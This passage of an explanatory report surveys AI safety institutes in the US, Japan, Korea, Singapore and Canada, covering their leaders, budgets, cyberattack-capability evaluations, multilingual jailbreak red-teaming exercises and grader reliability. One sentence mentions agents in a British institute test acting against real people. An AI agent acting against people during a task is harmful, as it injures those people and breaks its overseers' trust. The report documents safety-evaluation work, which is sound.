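Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

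The institute could use more money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, a ratio roughly consistent with the £66 million that UK AISI listed in June. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more funding and support, but a larger budget is so far only a hope. The $10 million figure dates from after the reported change, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

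The critics' case is stronger, because reporting to the White House makes political control more direct. But the institute was never independent of the president. It belongs to a department run by a member of his cabinet, and the White House had reportedly intervened over Burns months before the planned move.

That control is harder to check now that the institute has stopped publishing its results. Outsiders could previously compare them with results from UK AISI and the developers. Now they would have no easy way to tell whether someone had softened a finding, though there is no public evidence that anyone has.

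MeriTalk reported in April that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wanted to make the institute a permanent unit of NIST by law. That would make it harder for an administration to move or abolish it, but the law would not require publication of test results unless Congress included that too.

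## Who leads testing in Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada, and what have the institutes tested together?

None of these four institutes is publicly known to have tested an unreleased frontier model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They have mostly issued guidance, developed testing tools, funded research and tested models already available to the public. Korea's institute comes closest to pre-deployment testing, because it has assessed some Korean systems before they went into service.

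| Country | Host body | Head | Came from | Last confirmed in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Akiko Murakami, since 2024 | IBM Japan; Sompo | October 2026 |
| Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Kim Myuhng-joo, since November 2024 | Seoul Women's University | 19 November 2026 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Lam Kwok Yan | Academic computer security | Unconfirmed for late 2026 |
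| Canada | Federal industry department | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Japan

The Japanese government opened its institute on 14 February 2024 inside IPA, a public agency that works on software and cybersecurity. Murakami runs it part-time and was still director in October 2026, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026).

She joined IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo in 1999 and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021, where she ran the digital work. She still has two jobs at Sompo, including group chief data officer of the parent company, according to the career summary in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). These jobs leave her less time for the institute, but they are a milder conflict of interest than a job at an AI developer would be, because an insurer buys AI rather than building frontier models.

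Two of her colleagues seem closer to the technical work. Satoshi Sekine, one of three deputy directors, presented the overall plan for the institute's benchmark project in May 2026. He also belongs to the National Institute of Informatics. In a May 2026 talk on responding to AI incidents, Kazuaki Nimura described himself as chief researcher and technology lead (Nimura, 2026, in *AI-IRS*). By July the institute had a "safety verification group", but its organisation chart doesn't name the group's leader.

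For its first two years, the institute mainly helped companies test their own systems. It published one guide to what an evaluation should cover and another to red teaming, or attacking a system's safeguards. In September 2025 it released free software and test data based on the two guides. The benchmark project, JAI-Trust, is meant to give Japan shared tests for generative AI. Its eight working groups cover subjects that include bias, disinformation, jailbreaks, data leaks and agents.

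Testing models itself came later for the Japan AI Safety Institute. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, dated 31 March 2026, the institute said it would "start building" an environment for third-party evaluation and then use it to study how people might abuse frontier models. It had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic five months earlier, and it signed one with OpenAI in May 2026. But the March report still described working with companies on safety assessments as something Japan needed to explore, so the Anthropic memorandum had probably not given the institute early access to models.

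The institute has since published at least two evaluations of how well released models can write code for cyberattacks. In the first, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The institute called GLM-5.2's ability "limited". On 30 October it published results for the next version, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3's ability was more than twice its predecessor's. If the institute used the same scale, GLM-5.3 scored above 5.6, which would put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. This comparison is rough because the tasks or settings may have changed between the two tests, but it suggests that a "limited" rating can be out of date by the next model version.

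In *主催者挨拶* (村上, 2026), her opening slides for a JAI-Trust event in May, Murakami called the institute a "public third-party body" that verifies safety and reliability from an expert and neutral position. Less than two months earlier, the institute had written that it still had to build third-party evaluation, so in May the phrase described what it hoped to do more than what it had done. The October report on GLM-5.3 is better evidence for her description.

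The institute is also small. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, some of them part-time, and estimated that the British institute had about 200 and the American one about 60. A cabinet plan from December 2025 calls for roughly doubling the institute's staff. The institute says recruitment is hard because AI specialists are scarce and civil service rules limit what it can offer them. Its staff also work across several organisations with different rules on handling information, which slows them down. This arrangement could matter for pre-release testing because a developer would want to know exactly who could see an unreleased model.

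### Korea

Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of ETRI, a government-funded research body. Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, was a professor at Seoul Women's University. Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership* describes him as a computer scientist with more than 30 years' experience in security and digital ethics. He was still director on 19 November 2026, when the journalist 김 (2026) interviewed him in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. It is unclear who leads the testing under him.

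Kim said the institute had carried out safety evaluations for the government's project to build Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Kim said it had also taken part in assessments for the internet company Kakao and for the National Assembly before they began using AI. These are pre-deployment tests in the ordinary sense, but testing a system before the National Assembly adopts it differs from testing an unreleased frontier model, because the system may use a model that its developer released long before.

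The institute has also worked on more dangerous abilities. In January 2026 it hosted a four-day exchange on how AI could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. About 30 of its researchers met 11 Americans from the State Department, two national laboratories and US CAISI, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). The participants compared analyses of the risks and did not announce a test of any model.

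Of the four countries' leaders, Kim has been the most direct about the limits of testing without access. He said companies don't let the institute evaluate their models just because it wants to, and Korea would have to secure access through diplomacy and law while it improves its skills. He also said the institute supplies evidence, while companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict some of its functions.

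Kim also thinks the tests have to change. Fixed questions reveal little about what an agent will do, so testers need to watch it use tools and finish whole tasks in a virtual environment. In cybersecurity, that means following a model from finding a weakness to entering a system and reaching its goal. These tests are expensive because they run longer and need repeating. He expects specialist companies to take over some of the work, because testing for help with chemical weapons and testing for products that addict teenagers need different experts.

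The institute has asked the government for a facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. In August, agents in one of the British institute's tests acted against real people, which is a good reason to build one.

### Singapore

In 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute, under the centre's executive director, Lam Kwok Yan. Lam is a computer science professor who specialises in security and previously taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, does much of the related policy and testing work, and Wan Sie Lee has been the official most closely associated with it. It is unclear whether Lam or Lee was still in post in late 2026.

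IMDA has produced free testing software and runs a red-teaming challenge in which people from several Asian countries use their own languages to try to get harmful or biased answers from models. The first challenge used released models, including versions of Claude and Llama. Japan's institute has taken part repeatedly, and in January 2026 it brought private security companies. Singapore's institute has also worked with Korea's to study methods for testing agents.

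This work depends less on early access than British or American testing does, because a model's behavior in Malay or Tamil is worth measuring even after release. Developers may not have examined it closely.

### Canada

Of these institutes, Canada's is the least like a testing laboratory. The federal government launched it in November 2024 inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department, with C$50 million over five years. It is unclear who heads the institute.

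The Canadian institute's better-known figures work in its research programme, which the research organisation CIFAR runs separately. CIFAR chose Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, as co-directors. Papernot studies the security and privacy of machine learning, so he has the background to judge a test. But he and Régis direct research funding, and neither appears to run evaluations for the government. It is unclear whether both still held these roles in late 2026.

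Canadian experts have taken part in tests with other countries. For Canada, these joint exercises are the clearest public evidence of government testing.

### The three joint exercises

The International Network, which the United States convened in San Francisco in November 2024, ran the joint exercises. Its ten members are Australia, France, Kenya, the European Union and the six countries in this reference. The exercises all used released models, unlike the British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in autumn 2024. Their main purpose was to find out whether institutes could run the same test and get comparable results.

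American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, in time for the November meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on use of several languages, and on whether it made claims that a supplied text did not support. The testers found that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. Two institutes that download Llama and run it on different equipment may compress it differently, and would then be testing slightly different versions of the model.

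Singapore led the second exercise, whose first results appeared in February 2025. Institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human reviewers and another language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the reliability of the automatic grader also varied.

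The third exercise, reported in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led tests on cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, not ranking the models. This was sensible because an agent test has many more settings than a quiz, and a ranking would have mixed up differences between models with differences in how the tests were set up.

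### How two institutes can disagree about one model

The grading problem from the second exercise shows how this can happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two institutes share 1,000 English answers and 1,000 Korean answers from one model. 100 of the English answers and 120 of the Korean answers are actually harmful, so the model is somewhat less safe in Korean.

The first institute uses an automatic grader that catches 90% of harmful answers in English but only 60% in Korean, and never flags a harmless one. The grader counts 90 harmful answers in English and 72 in Korean, so the institute reports rates of 9% and 7.2% and concludes that the model is safer in Korean. The second institute has fluent speakers read all the same answers from the same model. It finds rates of 10% in English and 12% in Korean and concludes that the model is safer in English, although neither institute has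 made an arithmetic mistake.

The first institute could correct its figure if it knew what share of harmful answers its grader caught, since 72 ÷ 0.6 = 120. To estimate that share, it would need Korean speakers to check a random sample that included answers the grader had passed as safe, because the missed cases are among those. In a sample of 200 Korean answers, only about 24 would be harmful, so the estimated catch rate of 60% would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. The corrected rate could then easily be anywhere from about 10% to 14%, and the lower end is hardly different from the English result.

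Translation can cause a similar disagreement at an earlier stage. A literal translation of a harmful request may sound odd or lose its meaning, and the model may then fail to answer it for reasons unrelated to its safeguards. Based on the second exercise, the participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and tougher checks on automatic graders.

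Kim wants other countries to accept Korean test results so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market. But he also warned that a model can score differently in English and Korean, so a foreign score isn't enough to show whether it is safe for Korean users. These two points are compatible if institutes agree on methods, test in their own languages and share the results. That would save companies less work than Kim might hope, because no single score would be accepted everywhere.

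### The network's new name and coordinator

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had dropped "Safety" from its own name six months earlier.

Kim had described a related change two months earlier, telling Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that institutes were moving from theoretical threats towards security risks such as malicious use. He also said cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy, and that Britain was about to take over the leadership. The United Kingdom was the network's coordinator in July 2026, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute, and there is no sign of a change since.

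At its next meeting, in India in February 2026, the network published a document on where its members agreed about evaluation and which questions remained open. Members agreed, among other things, that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. The purpose matters because an institute comparing models would reasonably choose different settings from one looking for the most a model can do, and their scores would then differ.

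There does not appear to have been a fourth joint exercise. According to Murakami's slides from May 2026, Japan leads the network's joint testing, but the list of international activities that 春夏冬 compiled from the institute's website includes no new exercise between July 2025 and October 2026. Some cooperation has moved to pairs of countries. On 8 and 9 October, 30 researchers and engineers from the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first technical workshop. They discussed testing across languages and cultures, and the Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text. The two institutes did not announce a joint test.
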